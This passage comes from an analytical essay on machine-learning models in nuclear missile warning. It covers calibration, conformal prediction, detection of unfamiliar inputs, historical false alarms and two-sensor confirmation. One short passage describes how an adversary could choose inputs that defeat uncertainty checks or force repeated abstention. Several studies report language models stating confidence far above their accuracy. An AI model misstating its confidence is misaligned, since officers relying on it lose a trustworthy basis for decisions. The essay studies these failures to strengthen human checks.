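Speed can also become a habit. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer. After their first spell with the timer, they kept working quickly without it. Crews who practise only at full speed might likewise not use the extra minutes commanders set aside for questions. Some of their drills would have to reward taking the full time, and include alarms in which the model is wrong but its reasons look right.

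## Whether a model can state its doubt about an attack it has never seen

A convincing explanation can hide the fact that an input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Crews would be safer if the software could also show when its answer was less reliable than usual. Most models already output a number that seems to do this. In the weather-satellite example it was 0.93, which an officer might take to mean a 93 per cent chance that the label was right.

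### Where the number comes from

Suppose the network in that example chooses among three labels: missile, space launch and false track. Its last layer produces a total for each one, say 4.5, 1.8 and 0. A standard formula called softmax turns the totals into scores:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the total for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. Since e^4.5 is about 90, e^1.8 is about 6 and e^0 is 1, "missile" scores 90/97, or 0.93, "space launch" scores 0.06 and "false track" scores 0.01. The highest of these scores is the network's confidence.

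This calculation doesn't check how often the network is right. The formula also forces the scores to add up to 1. An exploding gas pipeline fits none of the three labels, but the software still has to divide all of its confidence among them.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

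P(label is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 labels with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort n test cases into groups by confidence, then take a weighted average of the gap in each group:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the m-th group and |B_m| is the number of cases in it. The share of its labels that were right is acc, and its average confidence is conf. Here is an invented test on 1,000 tracks:

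| Confidence | Tracks | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 800 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. This low average could hide badly overconfident missile alarms. Suppose ten of the 800 tracks in the top row were missile alarms, also with an average confidence of 0.97, and only four of the ten were real. The ECE would still be 3.3 points, even if the engineers gave the alarms a separate row. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking instead at the largest gap in any group, which would be 57 points if the alarms had a separate row.

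A well-calibrated score can still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the overall average. A warning model could give every track the same score, equal to the long-run share of tracks that turn out to be real, and crews would learn nothing about which tracks are real.

### Overconfidence and a simple repair

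In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on simple yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate but much too confident. On small pictures of 100 kinds of object, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for an older five-layer design.

The likely cause is that training rewards confidence. The usual penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so raising p from 0.93 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.073 to 0.010. Once a large network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse.

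Temperature scaling corrects miscalibrated probabilities with little computation. Engineers divide all the totals by a single number T before applying softmax, and choose the T that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the weather-satellite launch would score 0.73 for missile, 0.19 for space launch and 0.08 for false track. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Engineers would also have to reset the alarm threshold of 0.80, or some alarms would no longer sound. In the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

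*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image models of its day were among the best calibrated. Overconfidence on familiar data is therefore fairly tractable, and the overconfidence of networks in 2017 is not enough reason to reject a warning model.

But temperature scaling assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples used to choose T. For a warning model, those examples would be peacetime tracks. A crisis changes the share of alarms that are real, as the base-rate example showed, and the tracks themselves might also look different in an attack.

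### Noisy data and missing experience

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, if thin cloud hides half of a rocket's plume, the visible half could be a missile or a fire, and training on more tracks wouldn't remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned, and more training data of the right kind would reduce it. A missile with a new type of motor, for instance, might give a clear signal that the model hasn't learned to interpret.

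If the doubt comes from noisy data, the next scan may resolve it in seconds. If it comes from a gap in the model's training, further scans will supply more of the same unfamiliar signal, and the officer has to look elsewhere for evidence. The officer can't tell from a single score which problem the model has. The score may not even be low, because a network can assign high confidence to something unlike anything in its training data.

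Two kinds of method try to measure what a model hasn't learned. One uses an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The software averages their scores and can show how much they differ. Five networks might score one track 0.93, 0.91, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94, and another 0.99, 0.97, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.88. The second track needs a person's attention. The method assumes that scores will differ on tracks unlike the training data. The scores may still agree if all the networks learned the same error. For example, five networks trained before the civilian launch pad opened could all misclassify the weather satellite as a missile.

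Bayesian methods replace each weight in a network with a range of plausible values, then average the scores over many draws from those ranges. Doing this exactly is impractical for large networks, so engineers approximate it. One popular approximation, dropout, runs the same input perhaps 128 times, switching off a different random set of units each time. These methods rely on the approximation capturing the uncertainty that matters.

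Ovadia and colleagues compared both families with temperature scaling under distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was built on. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity, rotated handwritten digits, tried unfamiliar news topics, and scrambled some of the facts in a set of 37 million advertising records. As the shift grew, every method became less accurate and its confidence less reliable. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted data but poorly on heavily distorted data, and on the advertising records it did worse than no correction.

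Ensembles did best on most tasks. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and making a single network larger did not help under heavier distortion. A track classifier takes little computing, so running five would add little to the load. Approximate Bayesian methods had mixed results. One was the most robust on the digits but was hard to get working on larger problems.

The researchers also gave the digit networks pictures that weren't digits at all. Most of the methods still produced confident answers.

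### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal prediction gives the user a set of labels instead of a single one, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the right answer. Engineers take n labelled tracks that the model hasn't trained on. For each they compute 1 minus the score the model gave the correct label, so a high result means the model did badly. If they will tolerate an error rate of α, they sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff q (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new track, the set contains every label k for which 1 − p_k is no more than q. Then

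P(set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 tracks and a tolerance of 1 per cent, q is the 990th result. If q is 0.95, the set contains every label with a score of at least 0.05. For the weather-satellite launch, those labels are missile and space launch. Displaying both labels is better than displaying 0.93, because it shows the officer which alternative to check.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the new track meets a condition called exchangeability, which means its result is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It then has a 99 per cent chance of falling among the lowest 990 of 1,000. A missile from a wartime attack isn't a random addition to a list of peacetime tracks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

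Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all tracks. At 6,500 potential events a month, a 99 per cent guarantee allows 65 wrong sets, and one of them could be for the only real attack. Engineers can set a separate guarantee for each label, but a 99 per cent guarantee for attacks would require at least 99 recorded attacks. With none, they could meet it only by including "attack" in every set, including those for clouds and brush fires.

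### Recognising the unfamiliar

Engineers can also build a detector solely to flag inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors treat low confidence from the network as a sign that an input is new. Others record the network's internal features for the training examples and flag any input whose features are far from them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied radar images of vehicles) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach can work reliably. A network learns only what it needs to tell its training labels apart. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to learn what separates a cat from a dog, so it represented dogs much as it represented cats. A standard distance method ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture about 54 per cent of the time (a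 score of 0.537), compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In larger image networks, keeping only the most relevant internal features improved detection of novel inputs by more than ten points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of novelty were often poor at detecting another, so engineers would have to know which kind to expect before choosing the features. Li and colleagues find the same basic mismatch in ensembles, bigger models and networks with an extra "unseen" label.

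The paper's argument concerns what the methods can guarantee. They can still be useful, and the paper accepts that they sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. But those tests can make a detector for a rare event look better than it is. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty, notes that measures based on precision, the share of flags that are correct, are more informative when unfamiliar cases are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary track in 100, a warning crew would see about two false flags a day.

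Any of these signals can trigger abstention, in which the software withholds its label and passes the case to a person. For example, if a wrong label does 20 times as much harm as asking a person, the software should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 20. But this rule works only with a trustworthy estimate of that chance, which is hardest to get for the unfamiliar cases where abstaining matters most.

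### When a language model gives its confidence

A language model that writes assessments can give a number for its confidence when asked. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that this number is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often its own answers are right. The paper adds that a model trained to continue text has no natural way to decline to answer.

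In tests, the best models do better than this suggests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A model that guesses among four answers and reports 25 per cent each time would average 0.1875.

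Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, a small, recent Google model, scored 0.367, so a buyer can't assume a new model is well calibrated.

One group of questions had answers that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models treated their answers as guesses and reported about 25 per cent confidence. This is encouraging, but the wording of such questions makes it fairly obvious that they cannot be answered, whereas a new kind of false alarm might look like an ordinary, answerable question.

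The results were much worse on a more unusual task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so the stated figure depended mostly on which model gave it. Judging whether a foreign leader has ordered an attack seems closer to this task than to a multiple-choice quiz, because models have had few chances to learn how often they are right about it.

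*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points in the models it audited. The gap was widest when the model's probabilities for its next word were spread over many options, a sign of doubt that did not appear in the text a user would read.

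Engineers may be able to recover some of that doubt. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The method greatly reduced calibration error in every model tested. It requires access to the model's internals, so a military user would need the weights or the developer's help. It also does not help when the internal estimate is wrong.

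### An attack that isn't in the archive

A warning model's training data would come from missile tests, satellite launches, wars fought with conventional missiles, and simulations. How much a nuclear attack would differ from that data depends on which of the three jobs the model does. If the model is a classifier that judges one track at a time, an attacking missile might closely resemble the training examples, because the rocket is the same type that the other side has fired in tests and its plume is as bright. The classifier could correctly label it "missile" with justified confidence.

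Other features would be new, such as the number of launches, their sites and any damage to the sensors. These features have more effect on models that combine sensor data or write assessments, so the models that contribute most to judging whether an event is an attack would also be furthest from their training data.

Simulated attacks can fill the gap in the archive, but a new simulation will then resemble the model's training data. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might therefore not flag an exercise tape like the one in 1979. A real attack would differ from the simulations in ways the engineers hadn't thought of, so it could resemble the training data less than such a tape would.

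An adversary could exploit the same weakness. It could make its first missile look familiar and harmless, perhaps by launching from a test range during an announced test. It could also keep the warning crew busy by producing odd signals that make the software abstain repeatedly. Temperature scaling, ensembles and conformal prediction do not protect against inputs chosen to defeat them.

Even if the detector works, an alarm it flags as unlike anything in the archive could be a real attack or a new kind of false alarm. The flag would change the odds of an attack only if one of these triggered it more often than the other, and engineers can't measure how often attacks would trigger it because none have been recorded. The officer learns that the model's score deserves little weight, but not whether an attack is more or less likely.

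This still weakens the second step of the ratify-or-ignore argument a little. The evidence suggests that such flags would catch some unfamiliar events and miss others, so an officer couldn't treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

Engineers could add checks that don't depend on a network's internal features. They know a few ways a large attack would differ from peacetime, and can write rules that flag more simultaneous launches than the archive contains, a launch from a site with no previous launches, or a sensor reading outside its normal range. The rules wouldn't cover every surprise, but a message such as "no previous launches from this site" gives the reason for the doubt, and might have kept the crew from mistaking the weather satellite for a missile.

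### Whether people use the doubt

A low confidence score helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, showing online workers a confidence score alone did not make them more accurate.

Prediction sets have done somewhat better. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments in which people did better with sets that grew when the model was unsure than with sets of a fixed size. Both kinds contained the right answer equally often, so the benefit came from the varying size. The paper criticises an earlier test of prediction sets for choosing images on which the model's single best answer was wrong, which made the sets look more useful than they might be in practice.

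Another group proposed letting experts choose only from the labels in the set. That might work in a hospital where new patients resemble old ones, but it would be reckless in a warning centre, because the set is most likely to leave out the right answer when an event is unfamiliar.

Sets also discard information about which of their members is more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains. An officer who saw "missile, space launch" couldn't tell whether the scores were 0.93 and 0.06 or 0.50 and 0.49. The paper regards calibrated probabilities as easier than sets for a rational person to use, though private knowledge complicates the use of both. An officer who knows about the civilian pad has information that the model lacks, and neither a set nor a probability shows how much to adjust for it.

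The best display for a warning crew would probably combine the set with rough scores and the reason for any doubt. The experiments used everyday tasks, without a crisis or a two-minute limit, so crews would need to try such a display in exercises before relying on it.

### "I do not know" at minute three

The crew should have given its first verdict by minute three of a land-based missile's flight, when radar confirmation is still two and a half to six and a half minutes away. If the software abstains at that point, the officer loses one opinion but still has time to seek others, and where to look for them depends on why the software abstained.

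| Why the software abstained | What more satellite data would add | What the officer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The measurements are faint or broken | Perhaps a clear answer | Wait for the next scans and ask whether another satellite sees the event |
| Two labels both fit | A longer burn or a clearer direction, which may rule one out | Check the launch schedule and the map |
| The event is unlike anything in the archive | Little that this model can interpret | Set the score aside, look at the raw data, call the radar sites |

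The officer also has to report any doubt to others, and the procedures that Hayes describes for regional warning leave little room for it. A crew that reports an event that didn't happen has made a "false report" and must send a cancellation, while a crew that fails to release a valid report has committed a "mission failure". Staff at the missile warning centre must also give users a "worst case" scenario while identifying anything they know to be false. Under rules like these, "I do not know" could easily become "possible attack" as it is passed up the chain.

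A model's abstention does not match the confidence levels that a commander reports to the president. "High confidence" has meant that satellite and radar agree. If the software abstains but radar then tracks 20 objects heading for North America, the commander should still be able to report high confidence that the objects are real. If the commander reports "low" only because a program abstained, the president might think the sensors disagree. The abstention should be reported separately, as a statement that one source of advice is unavailable.

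Regional crews already use a similar format for equipment. Hayes quotes a rule that each unit rates its coverage of an area by its sensors, processors or communications, whichever is in the worst condition. Commanders could add a rating for the model's experience of each area, so that crews would know before an alarm if it had never seen a launch from a particular missile field. They would then be less surprised if it abstained on a launch from there.

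The record of the March launch from near the Kuriles, published by the National Security Archive, describes a precedent for acting on doubt. Duty officers quickly sorted out "anomalies" in the computer displays. The White House official who wrote the record thought the officers might have avoided the threat assessment conference, but had heard enough on the line to consider it prudent.

Too many such calls would cause their own problems. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that presidents had received word of ambiguous threats several times in the preceding decade or so, partly because officers now start the process earlier, with less certainty. In some high-threat situations, a president might get a 30-second briefing and then six minutes or less to decide. The briefer could use one sentence to say that the software had abstained and when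 radar should settle the question. But people working under procedures that press for an early decision might take that doubt as another reason to hurry.

In a submarine attack with a 12-minute flight, radar might not report until the president's time to decide has run out, and an abstention at minute three could be the software's final output before then. Commanders would need to decide beforehand which actions an abstention permits. The safest rule would let it trigger reversible steps, such as convening a conference or moving the president, but would never count it as one of the two confirmations that a report of attack requires.

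## Whether officers can check a warning without understanding the model

Officers can still look for evidence elsewhere when a model abstains or gives a confident answer that nobody can explain. Earlier crews did this with warning computers without machine learning. In five well-known false alarms, people on duty doubted or dismissed the warning before anyone there had explained it.

| False alarm | What people checked | How long it took | What made the check possible |
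|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Whether the tracks had launch and impact points | Apparently minutes | The computers showed trajectories as well as an alarm |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Satellites and radars | Doubts in 1 minute, a verdict in 6 to 8 | Sensor data reached command posts by a separate route |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | The sensors, and whether the screens agreed | Minutes, though the alert lasted half an hour | The same separate route |
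| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | The number of missiles, and what other operators could see | About 5 minutes to report it false, longer to be sure | An idea of what a real attack would look like |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Where the rocket was heading | Several minutes | Time to keep tracking it |

### False alarms that began in the computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed a Soviet attack. This warning was harder to doubt than earlier false ones because it looked like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile fields, as Wright (2015) describes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

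NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The paper calls the usual story, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Officers rejected the warning without knowing any of this. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained how in a memo to President Carter, part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Some sensor data went straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the direct data didn't match NORAD's. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the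 satellites showed no launches, though both were working.

Brown said the final verdict came less than six minutes after the first alarm. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes from the data's appearance to NORAD's formal assessment. Either time would be fast enough against a land-based missile. Against a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, a verdict at minute eight would leave the president at most a minute to decide, because launching a response takes three to six minutes.

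The faulty chip of June 1980 produced a much less convincing attack. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

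*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists what made the command posts doubt the data. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were being shown different attacks. Officers could notice all of this without knowing about the faulty chip.

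The crews rejected the warning within minutes, but the engineers had more trouble explaining it. They settled on a 46-cent chip as the cause, yet in July, weeks after the warning, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

Dismissing the data didn't end the alert at once. SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines within two minutes, and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. The same fault returned on 6 June. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the displays, and that alert lasted 17 minutes.

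A famous anecdote about the 1979 false alarm may actually describe the one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In a third call, the aide said that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because the 1979 alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and a circuit writing 2s over zeros might produce the number 2,200, although not 250.

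The danger of these alarms is also disputed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were judging the risk of a launch, and on that they seem to be right, because starting bombers' engines is still far short of ordering a missile launch.

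### What officers mean by raw data

In 1979 and 1980, SAC's ability to check a warning depended on which sensors sent data directly to it. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine missiles, sent their data directly to all four main command posts. The other radars, including those on the polar route, reported only to NORAD. SAC could check a false warning of a submarine missile attack against both satellite and radar data, but it had only satellite data to check a false warning of a land-based missile attack.

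Calling this data "raw" is slightly misleading, because computers at the sensor sites had already processed it. Few officers could have made sense of an unprocessed infrared scan. The data was useful because it hadn't passed through the computer that was at fault. A modern crew could likewise use a plain display of each sensor's detections, provided the warning model hadn't produced or filtered it.

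The 1980 repairs followed the same logic. NORAD changed the format of its test message and added a screen so its own staff could see what it was sending to everyone else, which they couldn't do before. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also told commanders not to raise their forces' readiness in response to a computer-generated warning unless direct sensor data had confirmed it.

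Another repair ensured that all the command posts would receive the same information while NORAD used its backup computer. This removed the fault, but a future error might now appear identically on every screen. Disagreement between the screens had been one of the three things that made officers suspicious.

A learned model could remove another clue. If it were good at turning messy data into a coherent picture, it might discard the random jumps from 2 to 200 and display a steady, plausible attack. The only clue left would then be that no sensor had detected anything, and officers would notice this only if they could still see the sensor data separately.

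Advance notice can also work as a check. In November 1979, Brown had assured Carter that a repeat was impossible because nobody could connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. Test data nevertheless entered the live system as real twice the following March. In one case, on 6 March, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test, was connected by telephone and had warning lights on. They recognised the error immediately.

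### False alarms that began outside the computers

A direct sensor feed is much less help when the sensor has detected something real and the computer has misclassified it. On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon, which looked like a mass of missiles coming over the horizon.

A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. Suppose it sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds (an invented figure). An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent dozens more pulses. If the echo takes 2,610 milliseconds, it returns 10 milliseconds after the latest pulse. The radar pairs it with that pulse and reports an object 1,500 kilometres away.

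Brainerd Holmes, who ran the project for the radar's manufacturer, worked this out during a phone call at home, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. But NORAD's commander seems to have dismissed the warning on simpler grounds. According to Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a dramatised reconstruction, the computers showed no point of origin for the objects and predicted no impact points. Any missile has both, so an officer can check for them without knowing how radar works.

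Thule had few other ways to check the warning. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's official history, dates the site's first operational capability to 1 October 1960, four days before the alarm. The site did not yet have its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms. The next site, in Alaska, wasn't running until March 1961.

Retellings have added a good deal to this story:

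- Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats a claim that the radar reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. That would be remarkable for a station that the Air Force didn't rate as manually operable until the end of December. Wright also notes that accounts differ on whether the staff were calm or close to panic.
- Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* describes sites in Alaska and England as unable to confirm the attack. Neither was operating.
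- In the same retelling, a general calls off the alert on learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is in New York. Khrushchev was there, and it would have been a sensible thing to ask, but the contemporary accounts in Time give other reasons.
- An online history of the radar network, *BMEWS*, has the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex closing for hours. The complex opened in 1966. More usefully, the same history notes that the echoes' angles and speeds didn't match a real threat.

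Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to check his warning against. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more, and its computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that other operators at the site could see no missiles, but that the rules gave priority to the computer's reading. Ground radars couldn't confirm or rule out an attack until any missiles had risen over the horizon, many minutes later.

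Petrov reported a false alarm anyway, mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He later put the odds that he was right at about 50-50. He knew he was right only when no missiles arrived. Investigators eventually blamed the warning on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov said in interviews that he telephoned his superiors and told them the system had malfunctioned. Popular accounts often describe a different decision. Keating (2026), for example, writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov chose not to alert them. He also had no authority to launch anything. He contributed by passing on a judgement that contradicted the computer, and a crew with an opaque model would need to be able to do the same.

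Petrov's main check was to compare the warning with his idea of an attack, and it could easily have been wrong. An attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy the command system, or the satellites might detect only the first five of several hundred. An officer can make this kind of check without understanding the software, but it works badly against an enemy who does something unexpected.

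On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket that they thought might be a submarine missile. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Andøya to study the northern lights. The warning reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russia also had satellites watching the American missile fields, and the lack of launches there probably helped rule out an attack. How close anyone came to recommending a launch is unknown, because the Russian records remain closed.

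Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. With it, the crew might have resolved the warning in seconds. The American alert in March 1980 over the Soviet launch near the Kuriles also ended once officers knew where the missiles were heading.

This is only partly reassuring. Officers get a lot of practice. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections that might have threatened North America. But few alarms got as far as these five, and five successes out of five are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. The five alarms also happened when war seemed unlikely, or at least not imminent. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the American alarms could have been much more dangerous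 if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, the rule that satellite and radar must agree, turns this kind of check into a procedure. The officer doesn't have to understand either sensor, but someone must have established beforehand that the two fail for different reasons.

The chance that both give a false alarm is

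P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong)

The last term is the chance that the second sensor is wrong *when the first one already is*. It can be much larger than the second sensor's overall error rate.

In the earlier invented example, a billion hours of ordinary times contained 99 detected attacks and about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm had about a 1 per cent chance of being real. Suppose a radar checks each satellite alarm, detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. It confirms 98 attacks and 10 false alarms, so a confirmed warning has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. If the radar instead wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false alarms, it confirms about 1,000 of them, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

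The lack of a radar report is also evidence, as in 1979, but its strength depends on whether the radar is working. The table adds the crisis from the earlier example. The last row shows the result if there is a 50% chance that an attacker would have disabled the radar.

| What the officer knows | Chance of attack, ordinary times | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 1% | 91% |
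| Radar confirms, and its errors are independent | 91% | 99.99% |
| Radar confirms, but repeats 10% of the satellite's errors | 9% | 99% |
| Radar is working and detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Radar detects nothing, and may have been disabled | 0.5% | 83% |

In a crisis, if a radar known to be working detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 91 per cent to 9. An explanation of the satellite model's score is unlikely to change the probability as much. If nobody knows whether the radar is working, the probability falls only to 83 per cent, so Brown's report that the sensors were "operating normally" was an essential part of the check. The Alaskan radar's failure to confirm the Thule alarm, however, was not evidence either way.

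The table also supports Sagan's worry. In a crisis, a false alarm that both sensors share would look almost certain to be real, and the difference between 99 and 99.99 per cent wouldn't make anyone hesitate. Officers can't discover during an alarm that the sensors share errors, so engineers have to find this out in advance.

They could start by collecting false satellite tracks and counting how often the radar produced a matching one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 false tracks has a match, they would need about 3,000 without one. At 6,500 events a month, the satellites supply that many in two weeks. But most of these tracks are probably in places that no missile-warning radar covers, and the errors that produce faint false tracks may differ from those that produce a convincing false attack.

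### How a shared model spoils the check

If one learned model processes both the satellite and the radar data, it can fail on both at once, even though the sensors themselves fail for different reasons. The satellite track can also influence what the model classifies as a radar return.

Separate models can share errors too. Suppose one company builds a network for the satellites and another for the radars, and both train on the same simulated attacks. If somebody accidentally fed that simulation into the live system, each network would classify it as an attack, and the officer would see two confirmations. The 10 per cent in the example may be optimistic for such an error, because both models would make it nearly every time.

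Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists has asked whether AI may count as one of the two sources. If the AI only reanalyses data from the satellites, it should not count, because it can't reveal that the measurements themselves are wrong, though it might be better than the existing software at telling a missile from a cloud. If the AI analyses a different physical signal, such as radar or seismic data, the sensor is the second source and the AI only interprets its data. Engineers would still have to show that the AI's errors were independent of the first model's.

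The harder case is a model that combines the satellite data with intelligence reports and concludes that an attack is likely. The reports add information, but the satellite warning may have prompted some of them, and an officer couldn't tell how much of the conclusion rested on new information. It would be safer to treat the conclusion as advice and keep the two-sensor rule unchanged.

AI might be more useful for finding faults. Agahi suggests that it could examine sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate broken equipment or unreliable data. A program comparing what entered NORAD's message system with what left it would have caught the 2s in 1980, and NORAD later added one that used no machine learning. Fault-finding software could be useful even if it were opaque, because a crew could check the equipment it flagged and confirm the fault for itself.

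If the sensors were kept independent, so that the radar's threshold never depended on the satellite, some faint signals would be lost. One compromise is to use the fused picture for tracking and keep a simpler, separately processed radar channel for confirmation. The simpler channel would miss little in a large attack, the case that matters most, because such an attack should produce strong radar returns.

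None of this helps if the radar report arrives too late, as it may for a missile from a nearby submarine. Officers would then have only the satellite warning, the telephone and their existing beliefs about the political situation, which may also have come through a model.

### Two warnings about old and borrowed information

Coverage of the false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether reports are independent. The original account, published by CNN on 18 September and written by Lillis and Cohen, relies on four anonymous sources, as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler,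 2026) repeat CNN's account. Counting the four outlets as four independent confirmations would be the kind of mistake that dual phenomenology is meant to prevent.

Keating points out that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst behind the report used the AI, or how the error was discovered. The public doesn't know which model was involved, what the analyst gave it, or whether the report mentioned AI. Somebody may have asked where the claim came from, or another source may have contradicted it. The case would be a much better guide to checking AI if these details were known.

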